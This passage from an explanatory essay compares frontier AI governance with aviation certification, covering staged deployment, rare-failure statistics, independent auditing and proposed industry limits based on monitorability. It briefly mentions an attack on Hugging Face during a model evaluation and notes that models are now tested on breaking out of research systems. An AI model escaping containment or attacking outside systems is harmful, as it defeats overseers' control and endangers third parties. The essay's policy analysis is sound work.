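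**Staged authority.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes without live internet access, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. The Trident also moved in stages toward landing in fog.

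Each stage can rule out only failures common enough to appear in it. Suppose 5,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days. If none of those 3 million tasks leads to a serious failure, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that such failures occur less than once in a million tasks. If customers then give the model 500 million tasks a day, nearly 500 of them could still lead to serious failures. Some customers will also attack the model in ways employees are unlikely to, so the real figure could be higher.

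This method works only if the early stages are themselves safe. When a prototype airplane crashes on a test flight, the harm usually stays near the airplane. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, before anyone would normally expect outsiders to be at risk. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems and has its own models try to break out of them.

**Independent approval.** A manufacturer can't issue its own type certificate. OpenAI's guidelines give the veto to its own employees, though auditors are supposed to get enough access to check whether the safety case is valid. Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, has urged the US government to treat independence as central to auditing. Aviation approval isn't fully independent either, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, as it did for the 737 MAX. But the FAA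 can still refuse a certificate, and it grounded the MAX fleet after the second crash, against Boeing's interests.

An outside authority can also hold all developers to the same limits, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors by pausing alone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September. At the end of November, it proposed that all developers accept common limits and show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

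OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the actual next piece of text a one-in-ten probability each time has a perplexity of 10. Regulators could measure this easily and apply it to every company. But a touchdown limit is useful because we know what happens when an airplane lands too far along the runway, and nobody has established the perplexity at which people can no longer monitor a model.
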